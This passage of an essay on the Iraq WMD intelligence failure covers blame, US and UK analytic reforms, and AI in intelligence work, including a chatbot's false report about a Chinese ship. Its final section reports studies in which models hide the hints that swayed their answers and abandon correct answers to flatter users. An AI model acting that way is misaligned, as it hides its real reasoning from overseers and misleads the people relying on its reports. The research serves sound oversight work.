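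Thompson thinks individuals are responsible more often than such cases suggest. In his view, someone is responsible for an outcome if his action or failure to act helped cause it and he did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials often answer that someone else would have done the same. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this excuse works for one official, it works for every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible.

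Thompson uses a modified test of causation. Suppose two officials each approve a false statement, and either approval is enough to get it published. Each can truthfully say that the statement would have appeared without his approval. Thompson instead considers what would have happened if the other official had not approved it. Each approval would then have been necessary, so he counts both officials as causes.

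He also recommends describing the outcome precisely. It is hard to say which analyst or official caused the invasion. Even the senators who led the Senate inquiry disagreed about whether Congress would have authorised war if the CIA had said Iraq had no stockpiles. Rockefeller had no doubt that it would have refused, while Roberts said he did not know. It is much easier to say who was responsible for the words "beyond doubt" in the foreword. Blair signed it, Campbell worked on the draft, and Scarlett saw the text and could have objected. Similarly, the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force did not cause the war, but he could have passed on the doubts about Curveball before Powell spoke.

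Thompson accepts that this approach has a limit. The war killed 179 British service personnel, thousands of Americans and a far larger number of Iraqis, and missing caveats and unsent warnings, even added together, cannot account for all of those deaths. He still thinks investigators should identify individual mistakes, because otherwise they cannot tell which jobs to redesign. He criticises the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for refusing to do so, and points out that its report described failures to share information without identifying who had failed to share it. One of the commission's chairmen said a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart", which may have been true.

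### Testing the defences

Bush offered his own version of "I relied on the experts" when he said that "much of the intelligence turned out to be wrong". Cirincione (2005), in *Tortured Truths*, objected that this ignores how senior officials had shaped and selected the intelligence. The defence is also weak by Thompson's standard, which accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. A leader who could not have foreseen a particular mistake can still be negligent if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Bush and Blair knew that agents sometimes invent things, and by early 2003 they knew how little the inspectors were finding.

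The experts' advice was also changing. According to The Independent, Scarlett confirmed that intelligence from 7 March 2003 suggested Iraq had no missiles able to reach Israel. A report on 17 March said Iraq's chemical weapons had been dismantled and dispersed, and would be hard to reassemble. Both reports were still consistent with Iraq having hidden weapons, but by then a leader relying on his experts had less reason for alarm than in September 2002.

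Bush added that some of his critics in Congress "saw the same intelligence I saw" before voting for war, but they had not seen his daily briefs. Even if they had, Bush would be no less responsible for the war, though members who voted without asking enough questions would share the blame.

Having acted in good faith is a defence against a charge of lying, but, as Howard had pointed out, it does not explain the missing caveats. Blair told the Commons in 2004 that the evidence had been "less certain and less well founded than was stated at the time". His argument about risk was better. People were blaming governments for missing fragmentary warnings about al-Qaeda before 11 September, and Blair asked how they would have judged him if he had ignored more specific intelligence about Iraq and the threat had then materialised. That is a serious reason to act on uncertain evidence, but it does not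 justify describing the evidence as certain. He could have made this argument openly to Parliament and let members decide whether it was enough.

Both leaders also said that almost everyone had believed Iraq had the weapons. That widespread belief is a better defense of their suspicion of Iraq than of their decision to invade. As an excuse, it resembles the claim that someone else would have done the same. If a mistake could be excused just because many people made it, nobody would be accountable for the most widespread mistakes.

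Bush sometimes argued that he had no real alternative. In July 2004 he said the choice was between trusting Saddam and defending the country. Thompson says that officials who claim they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their options, so one should ask which options they had. Bush did have a choice in March 2003, because he could have given the inspectors more time.

*The Responsibility of Advisers* (Thompson, 2010) recalls stories that Chinese ministers could expect to lose their feet or be pickled in brine when their emperor's decision went wrong. Modern advisers usually defend themselves by saying "we advise, they decide". They can fairly say that they did not decide to invade Iraq, but they chose what to tell the people who did, and how certain to sound. The less a leader can check, the more he depends on his advisers to get this right. The analysts who assessed the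 tubes were therefore responsible for that judgment, even though Bush was responsible for the war.

Scarlett's case is harder to judge because Blair himself chose the strongest words. But an adviser who sees a leader overstate his advice should at least tell the leader. The Chilcot report said the JIC should have done this.

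## Reforms meant to make intelligence easier to question

In 2002, analysts had few rules for telling leaders how weak the evidence was. American agencies shared no scale of probability words, the JIC had no fixed vocabulary, and neither government required analysts to describe their sources in a standard way. Both governments have since written rules for this, and the United States has put some of its rules into law.

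### The American act of 2004

Congress passed its intelligence reform act in December 2004, mainly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. But several sections of the act deal with faults that the Senate committee had found five months earlier in the work on Iraq.

One fault was that George Tenet both ran the CIA and advised the president on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. When the CIA and the Energy Department disagreed about the aluminium tubes, the official who should have told the president about the disagreement was in charge of one side. *Intelligence Issues for Congress* (Best, 2010) describes how Congress split the jobs between a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and a separate director of the CIA.

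The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* also required the DNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", the red-team exercises they had neglected in 2002. But the requirement applies only "as appropriate", so an agency confident in its conclusion can still decide that it doesn't need a red team.

A second official must regularly check whether finished papers describe their sources properly, express doubt and separate evidence from assumption. This reviewer must not have helped produce any of the papers. In September 2002, by contrast, the CIA asked its own contractors to check its view of the tubes. Under current law, the reviewer also surveys intelligence staff every year about objectivity, which is probably a better way to find out about pressure than Senator Roberts's public appeals for witnesses.

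Finally, Congress required an official, usually called the ombudsman, whom analysts can approach about politicisation or poor work. The CIA already had one in 2002. The new ombudsman works in the DNI's office, and analysts at other agencies can go to the ombudsman after trying their own agency's procedures, or if they fear those procedures would expose them.

### What analysts must now tell their readers

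Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) contain the detailed rules. The DNI first issued Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 in June 2007. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) is the later version, which has since had some technical amendments. ICD 206 covers sources.

The NIE had attributed its information on mobile plants to multiple sources, although nearly all of it came from Curveball. The directives require analysts to cite their sources and describe what affects each source's quality, such as access, possible motives and the age of the information. ODNI also encourages analysts to summarize briefly how strong the sources are as a group and which matter most to the main judgments.

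Analysts must say which statements are evidence and which are judgments. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Under this rule, analysts would have had to tell readers that much of the argument about Iraq's chemical stockpile depended on what some tanker trucks were for. Analysts must also assess plausible alternative explanations and say whether a judgment has changed since the last paper. A reader in October 2002 would then have learned why the estimate of the stockpile had risen so sharply.

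ICD 203 separates likelihood, the chance that a claim is true, from confidence, which describes how good the grounds are for stating that chance. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst with one plausible but untested source might think a claim 75% likely but have low confidence in that figure, because a single interview could overturn it. Because people easily confuse the two, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

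The scale of probability words addresses an older problem. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues recount in *Value of Precision* (2017) that Kennedy took this as favourable odds. The officer who wrote the phrase had expected readers to take it as "not too good".

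The table sets the American scale beside the British one, which is in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American term | Meaning | British term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
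| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The United States and Britain share a great deal of intelligence but use different scales to describe probability. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

### The British changes

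Butler's committee wanted the JIC's chairman to be harder to influence. Lord Hutton had thought that Downing Street's suggestions about the dossier's wording might have "subconsciously influenced" John Scarlett, the chairman at the time, according to a British Academy essay. Butler recommended someone who had dealt with ministers in a very senior role and was "demonstrably beyond influence", and therefore probably in his last job. A chairman who doesn't hope for another post has less reason to please the prime minister.

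Governments have followed the first part of this advice better than the second. According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which drafts most JIC assessments, its head also chairs the JIC and is a permanent secretary, the top grade in most departments. But William Ehrman, who succeeded Scarlett, later became ambassador to China. Dame Madeleine Alessandri, who chaired the committee from 2023 to July 2026, is now the government's climate security envoy, according to the UK government's *Dame Madeleine Alessandri DCB, CMG*. Both chairs moved on to posts filled by the government, which Butler had hoped to avoid, though neither move suggests that anyone distorted an assessment. The chair still answers to the prime minister for supervising the committee's work. The present chair, Adrian Bird, was previously Chief of Defence Intelligence.

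The JIC's drafters in 2002 were on secondment and had no profession of intelligence analysts to belong to. In 2005 the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis to set standards and improve training. The post is now called Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), and its holder leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts.

PHIA maintains the probability scale, known as the yardstick, and a separate rating of confidence as high, moderate or low. Analysts base the rating on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. The last point is especially useful to ministers, who can use it to decide what to ask for next. PHIA's common standards also require full references, so that someone can later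 trace a judgment to its evidence. British assessments remain agreed texts, though, and ministers still don't see which members of the JIC had doubts.

Chilcot's report led to further changes, aimed at officials and ministers as well as analysts. In its response, the UK government told Parliament that it had worked to ensure "constructive challenge" in advice to ministers, and several departments set up programmes to learn from the report. The Ministry of Defence wrote a handbook, *The Good Operation*, with questions for officials to ask when planning and running a military operation. It encourages staff to challenge assumptions and their superiors to welcome such challenges. This advice is sensible, but it is only guidance, so a defence secretary can ignore a challenge without breaking a rule or having to explain why to anyone.

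### One judgment rewritten

In its key judgments, the NIE stated that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", and the agencies gave this high confidence. The following version of the biological half applies the later American standards to information that someone in the US government held by October 2002:

> Iraq probably has biological weapons (55–80%). Our confidence in this judgment is low. Nearly all our reporting on production comes from one Iraqi engineer. A foreign intelligence service interviews him, and we have no direct access to him. The only American intelligence official who has met him doubted his reliability. Satellite images confirm that sites he named exist but show no mobile plants. We assume that Iraq never gave up its old programme. Without that assumption and this source, our only evidence would be Iraq's motive and some suspicious purchases. In December 2000 we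 could not confirm that Iraq had made biological agents, and his reports account for most of the change in our judgment since then. Iraq may instead have kept only the ability to restart production. If inspectors search the sites he named and find nothing, we will lower our estimate.

A leader reading this would still think Iraq probably had the weapons, but would also know that the case depended on one man. The leader could ask the foreign intelligence service's government to let an American question that man, and would know which searches mattered most when inspectors returned in November.

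Another analyst could reasonably write "roughly even chance" instead of "probably", because the earlier illustration of a source who might be a fabricator gave only about 62%, near the bottom of the range for "probably". The standards require an analyst to choose a word and defend it, but they do not determine which word is right.

They would also have failed here unless the CIA had shared its doubts about Curveball, because most of the NIE's drafters could not have written the fourth sentence without that information. An analyst's description of a source is limited by what the handling agency shares.

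### Whether analysts are accurate

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a Canadian study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014). It took every forecast from about six years of reports by one intelligence unit, between March 2005 and December 2011, and experts checked what had happened. The main analysis covered 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities and clear outcomes.

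The analysts were right 94% of the time, if a forecast above 50% counts as a yes and any other as a no. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The unit averaged 0.074. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240.

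The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. In 2002 the fault had been overconfidence. When Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme, for example by reading 75% as 90%, the typical gap between forecasts and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They had chosen the adjustment to fit these same forecasts, so it would probably help a new set less.

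About 20% of the numerical forecasts had outcomes too ambiguous to score, and roughly 16% of all forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" that Mandel and Barnes could not turn into a number. Treating the forecasts with vague wording as 50% guesses raised the average score only to 0.097, so leaving them out does not explain the good result. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts and were able to code 2,013 that used verbal probabilities. These were again accurate and underconfident.

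These studies do not show that the reforms worked, because they make no comparison with the years before 2003 and the unit they examined was neither American nor British. They also test forecasts, which events eventually prove right or wrong. Whether Iraq had hidden weapons was a question about the present, and no event was going to settle it on a set date. Analysts who predict elections and coups well may still be poor judges of whether a secretive government has hidden weapons.

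Vague wording makes it harder to score American intelligence reports for accuracy. Stastny and Lehner compared US reports with a prediction market run inside the agencies and concluded that the market was more accurate. Because the reports seldom gave numbers, the researchers had asked analysts to read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. David Mandel replied in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*. He found that the analysts' own forecasts, updated after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market. The analysts' estimates of what the reports meant also closely tracked their own opinions. It is therefore unclear whether the study measured the accuracy of the reports or of the analysts who read them.

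### Whether readers understand the words

Sherman Kent, who did much to found modern American intelligence analysis, ran an informal test in 1951 of how colleagues understood the phrase "a serious possibility". The agencies had used it to describe the chance of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the colleagues who had agreed the text with him gave answers ranging from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

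Publishing a scale for probability words does not fully prevent readers from misunderstanding them. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues gave more than 200 volunteers sentences from reports by the UN climate panel, which defined "very likely" as a chance above 90%. Many readers put it well below that, even with the definitions in front of them. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the researchers printed the numbers beside the words in each sentence. The volunteers were not ministers, but a busy minister is hardly more likely to look up definitions at the back of a paper.

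The obvious remedy is to state probabilities as numbers. PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and "55%" could look more precise than it is. Friedman and colleagues tested whether using words loses information, using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The forecasts consistently became less accurate when rounded to match the probability words that intelligence agencies recommend, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained real information. The tournament's questions all had clear outcomes, however, so PHIA's worry may be more justified for a question like Iraq's anthrax. Printing a numerical range beside each word, as in the rewritten judgment, loses some of that information but leaves little doubt about what the analyst meant.

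### Whether structured techniques help

Agencies also teach structured techniques, set procedures for testing a conclusion. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. In 2002, analysts using this method would have had to list the possibility that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

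David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts in a study published in 2018. Half had just learned it and used it, while the others worked as they liked. The analysts judged the probability that a person belonged to each of several groups, using evidence from which the researchers could calculate the correct answers. Those using the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their conclusions were slightly less accurate. The researchers, however, cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging the answers across analysts.

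The experiment shows that the technique does little when the possible answers are already known. It is a weaker test of whether the technique would have helped in 2002, when analysts never listed the right answer. A 2016 RAND Corporation study offers mildly encouraging evidence on that point. It found that intelligence papers using structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than papers that did not. RAND could not show that they were more accurate, however, and noted that the agencies had done little to find out. Averaging cancels only errors that differ from one analyst to another, and in 2002 most analysts made the same error.

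### Iran in 2007 and Syria in 2013

American intelligence agencies finished an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme in November 2007, five months after the first version of ICD 203. The published judgments opened with an explanation of probability words and confidence levels, and included a table comparing the new conclusions with those of 2005. In 2005 the agencies had said with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They now had high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007.

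A footnote defined "programme" as work on weapon design and secret work on uranium. This excluded Iran's open enrichment, although producing the fissile material is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. Most people learned of the estimate from a headline saying that Iran had stopped. The definition was on the first page of judgments, but it should have been in the sentence it qualified.

The main finding has held up fairly well. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and that some activities continued until 2009. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the estimate had tied his hands on military action. The agencies, which had made it easier for him to argue for a war in 2002, made it harder in 2007, mainly because they published a conclusion he could not easily contradict.

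On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. David Cameron wanted Britain to join American air strikes and recalled the Commons for a debate on 29 August. That day he published a short letter from Jon Day, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), who wrote that it was "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. Day reported high confidence in the committee's assessments, except on the motive for the attack, and said the committee had tested the claim that rebels had carried out the attack. The government set out its legal case in a separate paper, so the JIC did not have to report intelligence and argue for a policy in the same document, as it had in September 2002.

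Cameron also told MPs that nobody could be 100% certain who was responsible and that they had to make a judgment. Blair could have made a similar argument about Iraq. The Commons rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272.

Many opponents accepted that the Syrian government was probably to blame but doubted that air strikes would help, and Cameron conceded that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. The vote was therefore not a verdict on the intelligence, but members could at least see how sure the JIC was and vote on that basis. No rule obliged Cameron to publish the letter or repeat its doubts.

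### Rules for analysts and freedom for leaders

The American and British rules were still in force in 2026. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists ICD 203 and ICD 206, and the sections of the 2004 act on red teams, reviews and the ombudsman remain in effect. In 2022 Congress added a requirement for annual training in the standards. PHIA published its current guidance in March 2025.

Fewer American staff now apply the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that cuts had severely depleted the National Intelligence Council. In November Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026) described the CIA as reluctant to lend staff to the council. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Gabbard had also closed the centre on weapons proliferation. Congress had provided for such a centre in the 2004 act.

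The reforms' main weakness predates these cuts. They give analysts detailed rules for expressing doubt but place almost no duty on leaders to pass that doubt on. If analysts today judged with low confidence that Iraq "probably" had a weapon, a president could still announce that there was no doubt, and neither he nor the analysts would have broken any of the standards.

Curlee cites the White House's July 2026 release of intelligence to support Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The release included a three-page CIA note about a supposed Chinese decision to defeat him, with no date, no named office and no description of its sources. Another note in the release, produced by CIA analysts, had all three and was more equivocal. Only an expert would have known what was missing from the first note.

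Leaders can also use the standards against analysts. In a fact sheet on its 2025 reorganisation, ODNI said Gabbard's team had found that a draft long-range forecast violated tradecraft standards to promote a political agenda "counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Promoting a political agenda would break the standards, but conflicting with a president's priorities does not, because ICD 203 forbids analysts to shape their work around any policy viewpoint, including the president's.

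Curlee points out that a DNI can rewrite the directive, and that the ombudsman reports to officials who may be applying the pressure. She wants Congress to write the standards into law and give the ombudsman the protections of an inspector general and direct access to the congressional intelligence committees. A director who withdrew or substantially revised a paper would have to give those committees written reasons and preserve any dissents. She would also require any intelligence document released to the public to show its date and the office that wrote it. She does not propose requiring a president who cites such a document to repeat its caveats.

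## What changes when an AI system does the analysis

The American rules on sourcing assume that the person who writes an intelligence report knows what its conclusion is based on. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command wrote a report whose conclusion came from a chatbot. The analyst wrote that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), who first reported the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. American forces had prepared to board the ship before anyone discovered that the claim was false.

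### The Chinese ship

The analyst had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest and asked the chatbot about it. According to Schuler's (2026) retelling in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, so the claim looked like ordinary analysis when it circulated within the military.

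Military aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials went back to the evidence behind the intelligence report, learned that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. This check required no special knowledge of AI, but apparently nobody had done it before circulating the report or planning an operation around it.

All of this comes from anonymous sources. CNN's story, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), attributes the planned interception to four people, but the boarding party to only two of them and the aircraft to two. One person said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The four may have heard about the episode from the same briefing, so readers cannot count them as independent witnesses. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying,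 or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) reports that a Defense Department official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports, and so neither confirmed nor denied the story.

Intelligence officers have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the American government accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none.

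In the 2026 ship case, AI changed who did the analysis. Martin's *ai and expertise*, in the September 2026 issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes intelligence as a delegation. Leaders cannot watch a foreign government or interpret what it does, so they hand both tasks to an intelligence service. The analyst in the ship case handed the interpreting on to software, apparently without telling the report's readers. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no standard way to catch them.

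### Tracing a conclusion to its sources

CIA cables and emails recorded doubts about Curveball, but the agency kept them from the people who needed them. When a language model produces a conclusion, there may be nobody who knows what it is based on. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could help if the written reasoning shows what led to the answer, and researchers have tested whether it does.

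In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint is the likely cause, because nothing else has changed. The researchers then check whether the model mentioned the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

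Later models were still easy to sway. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, and hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of their answers, depending on the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced, looking separately at the reasoning and at the final answer that a user would normally read.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of influenced answers |
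|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint about two thirds of the time, compared with about 12% of the time for someone who also read the reasoning. An agency that uses such a model should therefore save its reasoning and let reviewers read it. The true miss rates may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted any keyword from the hint as a mention, and a model can refer to a hint without acknowledging that it mattered.

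Human analysts are an imperfect standard of comparison. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people often cannot say what influenced their judgments, and give plausible reasons instead. But a colleague can ask an analyst which reports he read and whom he spoke to, and check the answers.

AI could also make tracing easier. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that finished reports leave out much of an analyst's work, including the alternatives he considered and the biases he suspected in his sources. It proposes that analysts use AI to record every step in a searchable log. In 2002, readers of such a log could have seen how much of the biological case came from one man. The log would be most reliable as a record of which documents the analyst and the software consulted. Its account of why the software reached its conclusion would have the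 weakness that the hint experiments exposed.

Sources may also get worse. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), which the CIA published in March, advises officers who run agents to watch for fabricators using AI. Curveball had to invent his story himself and keep it consistent through many interviews, whereas a fabricator with a chatbot could produce supporting documents in an afternoon. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, said in August that adversaries' use of simple AI tools was undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Defense One (2026) reported that he also credited AI with enabling missions his forces could not have carried out years ago.

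### What happens to caveats

In 2002, drafters lost caveats when they condensed long papers. Language models tend to make the same mistake when they summarise. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models summarise scientific papers and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. The models often turned a limited finding into a general one, for example by changing "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective". The odds of such an overstatement were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem.

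Agencies want AI for this kind of work. The Defense Intelligence Agency has put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network, and the CIA plans to give its analysts AI "coworkers" for basic tasks such as drafting and editing, according to ExecutiveBiz. An edit that removes "we judge" for style changes the meaning, whether a person or a program makes it.

A separate problem is calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Long Phan and colleagues collected very hard academic questions and asked models to state their confidence in each answer. In the early results, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points. The test made the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because its designers kept only questions that leading models had failed. But intelligence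 questions can be just as hard, and nobody knows in advance which ones a model will get wrong.

Language models guess when they are unsure partly because of how developers score them. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. If the tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and the model would score better by saying "I don't know".

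OpenAI's figures for two of its models on a test of factual questions show how large the difference can be.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The first model scores slightly higher when only right answers count, but an analyst using it would receive almost three times as many wrong answers. Developers can therefore train a model to express doubt. An agency should ask how often a model is wrong when it answers, as well as how often it is right.

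Edmondson, who works for the Office of Naval Intelligence, is more worried about the analysts. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, also in the September issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, Edmondson argues that digital systems that reward speed and readable output gradually make restraint harder to sustain, usually without causing an obvious error at first. The ship report is a good example of readable output. A model can easily fill in the phrases that the American standards require, such as "likely" and "moderate confidence", even when nobody has worked out a probability or examined the evidence. Readers have less reason to be suspicious of such a report than of a badly written one.

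### When several models agree

A cautious official might put the same question to a second model. By Goldman's test, the second model's agreement means little if it tends to repeat the first model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time.

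The more accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported a similar trend in 2025, and found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods, so these results are not very surprising.

Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree they are right 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94% of the time. If instead the second model has a 70% chance of being wrong whenever the first is wrong, both are right 74% of the time and both are wrong 14% of the time, so when they agree they are right 0.74 / 0.88 ≈ 84% of the time. Agreement from the second model then raises the chance that the first model's answer is right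 by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 14 if their errors were independent.

Asking one model the same question ten times adds even less corroboration, because all ten answers come from a single source, as Curveball's 112 reports did. Repeating the question can reveal that an answer is unstable, but a model can also make the same mistake consistently.

Different agencies and allied governments may also be using versions of the same few models without knowing it. A former senior official told CNN that the American government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, two agencies could reach the same conclusion because their tools are copies of the same product. Scarlett's successors could then cite an ally's agreement as support, as he cited the French in 2003, but not know whether the ally had reached its view independently.

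They would, however, have a better way to find out. Kim's team measured shared errors by comparing hundreds of models on the same questions with known answers. Nobody could have tested the French and German intelligence services this way in 2003.

### Answers that please the user

Analysts in 2002 knew what their leaders believed, and some probably leaned towards it. Language models have a similar tendency, called sycophancy. *Lie to Me* tested six hints, and one of the two most effective appealed to this tendency.

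In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three chatbots questions in mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. The chatbots changed their answers to suit the user in 58% of cases. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15% of cases the chatbot gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The CIA analysts whom officials asked "again and again" about Iraq said that they had not changed their judgments, but a chatbot might well have changed its answers under the same questioning.

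Companies have a commercial reason to build flattering models. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that, when asked for personal advice, 11 models approved of what users had done 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who trains a model on its users' ratings will therefore tend to reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after releasing it because it was too sycophantic. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users.

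These experiments used older models, and most had little to do with intelligence. They still suggest that an official should not reveal the answer he hopes for. This is much easier with a model than with a person. Everyone at the CIA knew what Cheney thought about Iraq, but an official can open a new session with a model that has no information about him. He can also have one colleague ask for the case that Iraq has weapons and another ask for the case that it has none, then compare the evidence each receives.

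Hiding from an AI system the answer officials want does not help if they ask only one kind of question, and AI makes it easy to ask many. Even if only 1% of searches turn up a false lead, a program that runs 500 searches is more than 99% likely to find at least one. An agency that reports only the hits will then have something alarming to show about almost any ship or factory it investigates.

### Whether people check the machine

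Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than one would give a person's. Experiments have found it in some groups but not others. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI trusted it slightly too little. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this excess levelled off among those who knew more.

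Military training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that a group at West Point, the US Military Academy, was less prone to this bias and better calibrated about AI than the general public. The paper calls this initial evidence that training works. However, people at West Point also differ from the public in age, education and choice of career, so training may not explain the whole difference. The paper recommends similar experiments on more senior officers and on other branches of the forces.

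Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert, but the civil servants in the third did not. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to help accuse thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The researchers suspected that this had made them more careful, though it is unclear how long such care lasts.

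None of these experiments quite matches the ship case, because the participants knew when advice came from a machine. Officials preparing to board the ship apparently learned about the chatbot only when they examined the report. They trusted the claim because it looked like the work of an analyst, which they had long relied on, and not because a computer had made it. Automation bias may explain why the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, but a clear label on the report would have helped its readers more than training against the bias.

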